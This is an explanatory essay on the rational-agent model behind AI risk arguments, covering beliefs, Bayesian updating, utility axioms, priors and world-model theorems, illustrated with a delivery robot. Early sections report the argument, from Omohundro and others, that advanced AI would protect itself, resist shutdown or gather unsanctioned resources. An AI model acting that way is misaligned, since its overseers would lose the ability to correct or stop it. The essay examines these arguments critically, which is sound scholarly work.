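# Rational agents in AI risk arguments: beliefs, utility, planning and substrate neutrality

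## What the rational-agent model says and where it came from

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, a rational agent is an idealised decision-maker that holds beliefs about the world, ranks possible outcomes, and picks the action with the best expected result given those beliefs. Economists use the model to study consumers and firms, and AI researchers use it as a design target. Since about 2007, much of the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous has also relied on it. Writers who expect a very capable system to resist shutdown, for example, or to gather resources that nobody meant it to have, usually base this on what a rational agent would do in its place. The strength of such arguments depends on how closely real AI systems match the model.

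The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the writing on AI risk, defines a rational agent as one that has a utility function, forms beliefs about its surroundings, evaluates what each possible action would lead to, and takes the action that maximises its utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is to the agent. Strictly, the agent maximises *expected* utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. No agent can be sure of picking the action that will turn out best. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, gives the example of a man who crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was still the right choice given what he knew.

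The textbook's definition of an agent is far broader. It covers anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators (hands, motors, a screen). The environment is whatever lies outside the agent, supplies its observations and responds to its actions. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists thermostats as agents alongside humans, robots, corporations and nations. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heating, but it has no beliefs about tomorrow's weather and doesn't compare plans. Even a pocket calculator could count as an agent, since it displays "4" after someone keys in "2 + 2 =", though Russell and Norvig concede that viewing it this way would hardly help anyone understand it. They use "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not to sort things into two kinds.

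Agency in this broad sense comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it into seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to anchor on a reef, but it cannot plan. The agent in AI risk arguments has most of these capacities to a high degree, so conclusions about it do not apply to everything that counts as an agent by the textbook's test.

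The broad definition also uses the term "policy" for a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history of observations and actions. Someone could in principle write any policy as a table, and Russell and Norvig do this for simple cases. For chess, the table would need at least 10^150 entries, and the observable universe contains fewer than 10^80 atoms. A working agent therefore has to produce its policy from a compact program, and very different programs can produce the same policy.

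### A delivery robot and a door

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a loading bay to an office. The short route takes four minutes, but it runs through a door that may be locked. The long route takes ten minutes and is always open. If the robot finds the door locked, it has to turn back and take the long route, and it arrives after fourteen minutes. The robot cannot see the door from the loading bay, but it can see whether the corridor lights are on, and whoever locks the door usually turns them off.

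The building, the door and the people with keys make up the environment. The robot's observations are its camera images, and its actions are movements along one route or the other. "Take the short route if the lights are on, otherwise the long one" is a policy. Whether it is a good policy depends on several things, each of which belongs to a different part of the model.

| Part of the model | General question | The robot's version |
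|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | How likely is each state of the world? | How probable is a locked door, before and after a look at the lights? |
| World-model | What would each action lead to? | What happens after the robot reaches a locked door? |
| Utility function | How good is each outcome? | How much worse is arriving after fourteen minutes than after ten, or after four? |
| Expected utility | Which action is best on average? | Does the chance of saving six minutes outweigh the chance of losing four? |
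| Planning | Which course of action, over several steps, is best? | Is it worth asking someone about the door before setting off? |

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was trying to build self-improving software, described the model as a sequence of steps in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). The agent lists its possible actions, uses its beliefs to work out the likely consequences of each, computes each action's expected utility and takes the action with the highest. Then it observes what happens and revises its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

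Beliefs and utilities are separate in the model. If the parcel holds blood for an operation that starts in twelve minutes, a fourteen-minute delivery is a disaster, so the robot may do better to take the long route, even though the door is no more likely to be locked than when the parcel held stationery. If the caretaker starts locking up earlier, the door is more likely to be locked, but the value of a quick delivery stays the same. The robot also must not raise its estimate of the probability that the door is open just because an open door would be convenient. People do this all the time, which is one reason the model describes them poorly.

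### From decision theory to AI

Russell traces the rational-agent model to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not about ends. He then follows it to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that one should maximise the expected value of the outcome, and to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with utility, an internal quantity, as the measure of value. These proposals left open where the probabilities and utilities come from. Nobody carries a list of them in their head, so twentieth-century decision theorists set out to infer both from the choices people make.

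In his essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made the first serious attempt to measure how strongly an ordinary person believes something. He wrote it in 1926, and it appeared in 1931, after his death, as Suppes notes in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*. Ramsey assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want, so their choices among bets are evidence of both their beliefs and their desires. By 1929 he had changed his mind about the psychology. In the short note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Within three years he had used the same mathematics both to describe people and to set a standard they might fail to meet, and writers on AI still use it both ways.

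John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944 and proved that anyone whose preferences obey them chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their result covered gambles with known odds, like a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to cases like a horse race, where people may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same horse winning. The robot's door is a case of this second kind, because the robot isn't given the odds.

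Artificial intelligence adopted the model to define its goal. Russell recounts that in the 1940s and 1950s the new field needed a definition of an intelligent machine. Some researchers tried to imitate human thought, but the field settled on rationality, judging a machine more intelligent the better its choices can be expected to serve its goals. In what Russell calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that serve it. A route-finder gets a cost function and looks for the path that minimises it. A reinforcement learner gets a reward function, which scores its behaviour during training, and learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Russell now thinks the standard model is unworkable as a basis for further progress, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He would replace the fixed objective but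 keep the maximiser, which would start out uncertain about the human preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

### Predicting machines nobody had built

The writers who brought the rational-agent model into debates about AI risk were worried about systems that did not exist, so they could not study them as economists observe people or AI researchers test programs. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) opens with the problem that a self-rewriting machine looks unpredictable, since anyone who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's. He argued that the theory of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage could help predict what such a machine would do. Economists' rational agent describes humans badly, he said, but it would describe AIs much better, because a self-improving system would look for its own irrationalities and remove them. The accompanying paper, *The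 Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), describes self-improving systems as converging on a single architecture drawn from von Neumann's work. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) builds on this to derive tendencies, including self-protection, that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design".

Much of the model's appeal is that it is meant to apply however a system is built. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro says he does not care whether a system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because all of them face the same pressures. If he is right, a forecaster can say something useful about a machine without seeing its code.

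Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, explained how such a forecast could work. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. This requires knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the streets. Similarly, someone too weak at chess to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster can still predict that Kasparov will win.

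A reader commented under the post that this was not strange. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. That seems right, and it limits what the example can prove, because predicting from goals requires only a system that steers reliably towards a target. Beliefs and planning let a system reach its target in a wider range of circumstances. The friend can find a way round a closed road he has never encountered before, while a thermostat can do nothing about a broken heater.

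Yudkowsky's method still depends on knowing the goal, a requirement the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to loosen. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives three grounds for predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a goal they chose. It may be a digital copy of a human brain and have inherited that person's motives. Or there may be intermediate aims that would help with almost any final goal, in which case one can predict some of its behaviour while knowing "virtually nothing" about its final goals. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the pioneering work on this third possibility. Here the forecaster needs to know very little, but the machine must have final goals and be good at working out what serves them. The second condition is part of what Bostrom means by "intelligence", which is roughly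 skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

### Built-in and as-if maximisers

A machine can meet those conditions in two ways, and much of the later disagreement comes from confusing them. A *built-in maximiser* contains a utility function and computes which action scores best. An *as-if maximiser* makes choices that a utility function can describe, whatever goes on inside it.

Russell and Norvig give an example of the as-if kind. A vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares, and its whole program is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. If it earns a point for every clean square at every moment, over a thousand moments, no other agent can expect to do better. It is perfectly rational by that measure, yet it contains no utility function and never considers consequences. If it also loses a point for each movement, the same program does badly,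 because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. Nothing in the machine favours one measure over the other, so the utility function comes from the person scoring it.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, draws the same distinction in different terms in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He calls a utility function prescriptive when programmers write it into the AI's program, and descriptive when it is an abstract formalisation of preferences the agent has in some other form. Programmers can easily change what an agent pursues by replacing a prescriptive function, but a descriptive function is not a component they can replace. Armstrong points out that many designs, including neural networks, are not built around a utility function, and neither are humans. He therefore does not assume one when he argues that highly intelligent agents could have almost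 any goal.

Definitions of agency divide along similar lines. A behavioural definition depends only on what a system does in response to what it observes. A cognitive definition depends on the processing in between, for instance on whether the system searches through possible plans and scores them against an objective. A problem with the behavioural definition is that almost any conduct maximises some utility function if one may choose the function afterwards. A robot that drives in circles all day maximises a function that rewards driving in circles. Behaviour alone also makes it hard to distinguish a system that pursues a goal clumsily from one that pursues a different goal well. The cognitive definition is hard to apply because nobody has a clear account of what it takes for a network of artificial neurons, or a human brain, to represent an objective explicitly.

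Armstrong offers a stricter, informal behavioural test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is probably among its goals. The circling robot could still pass if it always finds its way back to its circle, and a thermostat passes easily, so the test can detect steering toward an outcome but can't establish that the system plans.

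A system that computes expected utilities and one that only acts as if it does can behave differently in new situations, which matters for risk arguments. For example, two delivery robots might behave identically for a year. One follows a fixed rule, taking the short route before six o'clock and the long route after. The other estimates the chance that a door on the short route is locked and computes expected utilities, which have so far led it to the same choices. If the building's owner then removes the door, the second robot will take the short route at any hour once it learns of the change, while the first will keep taking the long route in the evening until somebody rewrites the rule. The year of records would have supported the same as-if description of both robots. Arguments about how an advanced AI would treat an off switch or an unguarded server concern new situations like this,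 so they need a utility function that will keep fitting the system's behaviour. A mechanism that computes consequences would be one good reason to expect that it will.

Omohundro saw that the theorem alone does not establish such a mechanism. As he states it in the *AGI-08 Talk*, an agent must behave *as if* it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation, which is a claim only about behaviour. He then adds a separate argument for the mechanism. A system's goals may at first be implicit in its algorithms, but a system that can foresee its own later modifications will want them to serve its present goals, so it has a reason to state those goals explicitly and protect them. This argument is a prediction about self-modifying machines, and no theorem supports it. It also assumes a system that already models the future, reasons about the effects of its actions and cares about outcomes,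 and is therefore most of the way to being a rational agent.

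## How the agent forms beliefs about its environment

The *hidden state* of the environment is everything that affects what will happen but that the agent cannot observe directly. For the delivery robot, this includes whether the door is locked. In the rational-agent model, a belief is a probability distribution over hidden states, which gives each possible state a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. The robot might give 0.3 to "locked" and 0.7 to "open".

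*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, separates the agent's belief about the hidden state from its world-model. The world-model consists of an observation rule, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. In Levine's simplified setting, the world-model stays fixed and only the belief changes. This setting can still describe an agent that is unsure how the world works, by treating the unknown facts as part of the hidden state.

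### Updating a belief

Each update takes two steps. The agent first pushes its old belief through the transition rule, to allow for what may have changed since it last looked:

predicted(z) = Σ T(z | y, a) × old(y)

Here *z* is a possible current state, *a* is the agent's last action, T is the transition rule, and the sum runs over every state *y* that the world might have been in before. The agent then conditions on its new observation *x*:

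new(z) = P(x | z) × predicted(z) ÷ P(x)

In the second step, the agent uses Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs after an observation. It multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the observation given that state, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one.

Suppose the robot's prior probability that the door is locked is 0.3. A light sensor reports "locked" whenever the corridor is dark. It does so 90% of the time when the door is locked and 20% of the time when it isn't, because people sometimes turn off the lights without locking up. The door has had no time to change, so only the second step matters.

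| State of the door | Prior | Chance of a "locked" report | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Open | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 0.41, and 0.27 divided by 0.41 is about 0.66, which is the probability that the door is locked given the report. This is lower than 0.9, the probability of the report given a locked door, because open doors are more common than locked ones, so false alarms make up about a third of all "locked" reports.

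If the sensor had reported "open", the probability of a locked door would have fallen to about 0.05. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each report is, is exactly 0.3. The robot therefore can't expect that looking at the lights will, on average, raise or lower its belief, because if it could, it should already have changed that belief.

The first step matters once time passes. Suppose the robot waits ten minutes, during which the caretaker locks an open door with probability 0.2 and nobody unlocks a locked one. The robot's probability for "locked" rises from 0.66 to 0.73, although it has observed nothing new. If the lights then come on, that probability drops to 0.25.

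This updating is only as reliable as the agent's world-model. Two "locked" reports in quick succession would bring the robot's probability for "locked" to about 0.90 if the sensor's errors were independent. But if the lights are off, both readings come from the same dark corridor, and the second adds almost no information. A robot that counts it as independent evidence will be too confident, and the remedy is to include the lights in the hidden state. Levine gives a starker case, a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone may update flawlessly on everything it sees and still deliver the pizza to the highway.

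Exact updating also takes a lot of computation, because the sum in Bayes' theorem includes every possible state. Three hundred doors, each locked or open, have about 10^90 combinations. No computer could go through them all, so a real agent has to approximate unless the doors are independent or follow some other simple pattern.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, justify the rules of probability by deriving them from an agent's choices about contracts. A contract pays or costs a stated amount in each possible outcome, and the agent must be able to accept or refuse any possible contract. It must accept a contract that cannot lose, refuse one that is certain to lose, and accept any sum or positive multiple of contracts it accepts. Sunehag and Hutter prove that exactly one set of probabilities then fits the agent's choices, so that it accepts contracts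 with a positive expected payoff and rejects those with a negative one.

Sunehag and Hutter derive Bayes' theorem from contracts that are void unless a certain observation occurs. For example, a contract might pay the robot *x* if the door is locked, cost it *y* if the door is open, and be void unless the sensor reports "locked". The robot should accept when 0.27*x* is greater than 0.14*y*, which is how it would bet if it assigned a probability of 0.66 to the door being locked. This only covers bets made before the report. Sunehag and Hutter define learning as keeping the same verdicts on bets afterwards, and not every Bayesian regards that as a core requirement of rationality.

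The argument that a rational agent needs probabilities depends largely on requiring the agent to have an opinion on every contract. Sunehag and Hutter grant that an agent with a single task may need no probabilities. For example, someone choosing between two equally good pizza companies at the same price only has to judge which is more likely to deliver on time.

### Where the prior comes from

The calculation started from an assumed figure of 0.3. The robot might have got this figure from the building's records, but it would then have needed an earlier belief about how past evenings relate to this one. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage the view that rationality requires consistent beliefs and Bayesian updating but does not constrain the beliefs an agent starts with. A parallel result in machine learning, known as "no free lunch", is that every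 learning algorithm favours some patterns over others and will fail in a world whose patterns are not the ones it favours.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to work for every pattern a computer could produce. His hypotheses are programs. Someone encodes the agent's observations as a string of bits, *x*, and picks a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the prior probability of the string as

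M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and the length is in bits. To predict the next bit, the agent divides the prior probability of the longer string by that of the string it has already seen.

The formula gives more weight to short programs because it treats each program as a series of coin flips. A particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a particular twenty-bit program about once in a million. Suppose the robot has logged the door every evening for 1,000 days and found it locked on weekdays and open at weekends. A short program that repeats the weekly pattern reproduces the log, and so does a program that repeats the pattern and then reverses it from day 1,001. The second program must also specify the day of the change, which takes roughly ten more bits, so it gets about a thousandth of the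 weight, and the robot expects the weekly pattern to continue.

Solomonoff's prior also limits how much worse its predictions can be than those of any computable hypothesis in the mixture. A predictor's loss at each step is the negative logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to what happened. If a computable hypothesis has a weight of 2^−50 in the mixture, the mixture's total loss will never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than 50 bits, however long the sequence runs. This is because the mixture is a weighted sum that includes the hypothesis, so it always gives a sequence at least 2^−50 times the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

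No computer can calculate this prior. Adding up the weights requires determining which programs will eventually produce the right output, and some programs run forever without producing anything more. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that no procedure can identify all the programs that will never halt.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, however clever its formula. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence it fails to learn by running it at each step and choosing the next bit it considers less likely, or either bit if it considers them equally likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it.

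One can still approximate the prior by running more programs for longer, and the estimate of M(x) then only rises towards its true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and Sterkenburg shows that the ratio lacks even this one-sided convergence, so one cannot be sure that more computation has brought a prediction closer to the ideal.

Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, combines this construction with planning, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the construction achieves. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it resolves many problems that trouble other accounts of induction. Sterkenburg is sceptical because a program's length, and therefore the prior, depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.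 Also, for any working predictor, one can find a machine that makes it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, so describing a neural network that way explains little about why it predicts well. The patterns that a real system's training has led it to favour matter more for forecasting.

### What competence reveals about a world-model

So far we have assumed that the agent has a world-model. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind instead start from an agent that performs well and show what its behaviour must encode about the world.

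In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps performing well when someone interferes with its environment. A thermostat is not such an agent. Levine points out that one wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will chill the room, because it responds to each drop in temperature with more cooling. To cope with such rewiring, an agent has to track what causes what.

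The theorem measures performance by *regret*, the gap between the expected utility an agent achieves and the best achievable. It rests on these assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine its score. Diagnosing a patient fits this condition, while steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
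- The agent knows which intervention is in force, and has low regret under every local intervention (one that resets a variable without reference to the others) and every random mixture of them.

Under these conditions, for almost all decision problems, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact at zero regret. When regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

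The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose the robot cares only about minutes, and the short route saves six if the door is unlocked but loses four if it is locked. The robot should switch to the long route when the probability of a locked door passes 0.6. To find out how likely the robot thinks a locked door is when the caretaker is away, an experimenter tells it that with probability *q* she will send the caretaker home and leave the door alone, and that otherwise she will lock the door herself. She then varies *q*. If the robot switches at *q* = 0.5, its probability *p* for a locked door in the caretaker's absence must satisfy 0.5*p* + 0.5 = 0.6, so *p* is 0.2. She repeats the experiment with the caretaker on duty, and a switch at *q* = 0.8 gives 0.5. Because the two probabilities differ, the robot is choosing as if the caretaker affects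 the door. Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure until they have the whole causal model.

Few real agents could satisfy the fourth assumption. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal structure, but their theorem does not establish how much.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) require the agent to do well on many goals instead of under many interventions. The environment now has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the current state, and its actions may affect what happens next. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's probability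 of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable.

From such an agent's policy, an algorithm can extract an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses the point at which an agent switches between two options. Suppose a robot faces a door that sticks on 30% of attempts. The experimenter has it try the door 100 times and lets it choose between the goals of having the door stick at most *r* times and having it stick more than *r* times. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is small and "at most *r*" when *r* is large. It switches when *r* is about 30, and dividing that value by 100 estimates the probability that the door sticks. A less competent robot may switch at the wrong value, but the limit on its failures bounds the error.

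For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound holds for a δ of 0.9 at a depth of 901, so even an agent that mostly fails must encode a good model if it can pursue long enough goals. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. At a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the bound for a one-in-a-thousand transition is nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can be generally capable and still badly wrong about unlikely accidents.

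The result also fails to hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind provides no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

Real agents fail at some kinds of goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, but the average error of the extracted model still shrank roughly as 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving a separate guarantee for each transition, using only goals whose success depends on that transition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability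 and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent cannot fully observe and, if δ is below one half, to agents that choose at random.

### A model in the policy, or in the agent?

Both theorems concern what an observer could work out from an agent's policy. A huge table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy them, but would contain nothing resembling a belief or a prediction. Richens and colleagues accept this. They prove that the policy encodes a world-model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorems therefore apply to as-if maximisers and don't show that an agent is a built-in one. A separate argument, from engineering, is that no such table would fit in a real machine, so a capable system must compress the information somehow, and an internal model is one plausible way to do it.

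The results of Richens and colleagues establish more than the older results in decision theory. Savage's theorem assigns beliefs and a utility function to any agent with sufficiently consistent preferences, but those beliefs may be unrelated to the facts. Richens and colleagues observe that one may even be able to assign a world-model to an agent that acts purely at random. Their method recovers the environment's actual probabilities, so an agent could not pass their test without having acquired that information.

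An agent may also know more than its behaviour shows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 200 runs of the language model gpt-oss-20b through a grid world in which the best moves are known. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. An observer who inferred the model's beliefs from those moves alone would have got them wrong, though three cases don't show how common such failures are.

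### Behaviour does not fix beliefs and goals together

The experimenter with the caretaker could calculate the robot's beliefs only because she knew that it cared about minutes and nothing else. Suppose instead that it dislikes being late, and treats a fourteen-minute delivery as if it had taken sixteen. It should then change routes when the probability of a locked door passes 0.5. If it switches at *q* = 0.5, it must see no risk of a locked door when the caretaker is away. The same choice also fits a robot that counts only minutes and puts that risk at 0.2.

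Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour could therefore come from someone who wants nothing and acts by rote, someone who wants to do exactly what they do, or someone who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. Watching the person in more situations does not show which description is right, because each can also account for the new behaviour.

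Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity, of the kind built into Solomonoff's prior, does not justify dismissing such descriptions as contrived. The degenerate descriptions are about as short as any description of the behaviour could be, whereas a realistic account of someone's aims and biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks simplicity is enough.

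Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict how it will behave in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments perform in its training environment, where the first succeeds with 40% of patients and the second with 60%. Doctors then want to use the system on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the AI could have, both consistent with everything observed in training. Under one, the first treatment would now succeed 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the first would succeed 80% of the time and the second 40%. Nobody can tell from the training record which treatment the system will choose. The theorem of Richens and Everitt avoids this problem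 because its observer sees how the agent responds to the interventions themselves.

Savage's theorem yields a unique set of beliefs and a utility function that is unique up to its scale, but it requires the agent's preferences to be consistent and to cover every conceivable option. An experimenter could do something similar with the robot, first offering it gambles on a fair coin to measure how much it dislikes delay, then using the result to infer what it believes about the door. This works if the robot applies the same standard to coins and doors. If it might not, the experimenter has to assume something about its beliefs, goals or reasoning that its choices cannot confirm.

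## How the agent ranks outcomes

We can use gambles to measure how much the delivery robot dislikes delay because of a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is about *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The lottery pL + (1 − p)M leads to L with probability *p* and to M otherwise. L ≻ M means the agent prefers L to M, L ∼ M means it is indifferent between them, and L ≽ M means it either prefers L or is indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed four axioms, which apply to all lotteries L, M and N.

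| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≻ M, M ≻ L or L ∼ M | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Preferences never run in a circle. |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N for some *p* from 0 to 1 | Anything between a better and a worse option is exactly as good as some gamble between the two. |
| Independence | L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any *p* above 0 and up to 1 | Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change the preference. |

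An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* for which

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢ × u(Aᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ × u(Aᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to the outcome Aᵢ. In other words, the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. It need not compute anything to do so, which means the theorem covers as-if maximisers as well as built-in ones.

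Each axiom excludes something that a sensible agent might do. Completeness excludes having no view about how two options compare. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of a voter who knows nothing about two candidates, as opposed to one who knows both and thinks them equally suited to office. A robot that refused to accept any chance of injuring someone, however small, for the sake of a quicker delivery would violate continuity. Independence requires that if the robot prefers a guaranteed ten-minute delivery to some gamble, it still does when there is a one-in-five chance that the sender will cancel the order either way. People often violate independence in experiments, and whether rationality requires all four axioms is disputed.

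### Fixing the robot's numbers

The robot's trip can end in four ways. The utility scale is arbitrary, so an experimenter can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The continuity axiom implies that each of the other outcomes is as good, to the robot, as some gamble between the best and the worst.

| Outcome | Utility | Equally good gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery, in four minutes | 1 | Set by convention |
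| Delivery by the long route, in ten minutes | 0.6 | 60% chance of a fast delivery, 40% chance of none |
| Delivery after turning back at a locked door, in fourteen minutes | 0.2 | 20% chance of a fast delivery, 80% chance of none |
| No delivery, ever | 0 | Set by convention |

The experimenter finds the 0.6 by offering the robot a choice between a certain ten-minute delivery and a gamble that gives a fast delivery with probability *p* and otherwise loses the parcel. The robot takes the gamble when *p* is 0.9 and the certain delivery when *p* is 0.3. At some value in between, it is indifferent, and that value, here 0.6, is the utility of a ten-minute delivery. This robot is reckless for a courier, since it would accept almost a 40% chance of losing the parcel to save six minutes.

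The same gambles show why the agent ends up averaging utilities. Suppose the robot takes the short route and the door is locked with probability 0.5. It has a 0.5 chance of a fast delivery and a 0.5 chance of having to turn back. Turning back is as good as a 20% chance of a fast delivery, and independence lets us substitute one for the other. The short route is therefore as good as a gamble with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 chance of a fast delivery and a 0.4 chance of none. The long route is exactly as good, so the robot is indifferent between them. This is the earlier robot that treats a fourteen-minute delivery as if it had taken sixteen. The general proof makes the same kind of substitution for every outcome of every lottery. Each lottery then becomes a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Its expected utility is the chance of getting the best outcome, and the agent prefers lotteries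 where that chance is higher.

The agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the scale and zero point. If *u* fits the preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. We therefore can't say that a ten-minute delivery is "three times as good" as a fourteen-minute one, because moving the zero point would change the ratio. A utility of 0.6 for one robot also doesn't mean the same as 0.6 for another.

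Suppose a more careful robot assigns 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 to the same four outcomes. It will always choose the same route as the reckless robot, because neither route risks losing the parcel and the careful robot's first three numbers are the reckless robot's multiplied by 0.025, plus 0.975. The two robots differ only when an option could lose the parcel, such as a short cut across a frozen pond. Someone who had seen only their choice of route couldn't tell which robot to trust with that short cut.

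Utilities also reflect an agent's attitude to risk. Someone with $1,000 may refuse to stake it on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. This refusal is consistent with the axioms. It means that the person's utility for having $1,000 is more than a fifth of the way from their utility for having nothing to their utility for having $10,000.

### Getting probabilities from preferences

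So far the experimenter has stated the odds of every gamble. Savage wanted to cover cases where nobody states the odds, like the robot's door, so he replaced lotteries with *acts*, which specify what will happen in each possible state of the world. For example, "take the short route" means a fast delivery if the door is open and a fourteen-minute one if it is locked.

One of Savage's axioms is that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of acts. Under his "sure-thing principle", if two acts have the same consequences whenever the door is open, the choice between them should depend only on what happens when it is locked. An agent that would rather bet on "locked" than on "open" for a large prize must also prefer that bet for a small one. The agent must also be able to divide the possible states as finely as it likes, for example by imagining a wheel with more and more sectors. Savage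 proved that an agent satisfying all his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, using a single probability distribution and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

The experimenter could let the robot choose between a prize if the door is locked and the same prize if a wheel with a hundred sectors stops on one of thirty she has marked. If the robot doesn't care which thirty she marks, it must regard all the sectors as equally likely. If it is also indifferent between the wheel and the door, its probability that the door is locked is 0.3.

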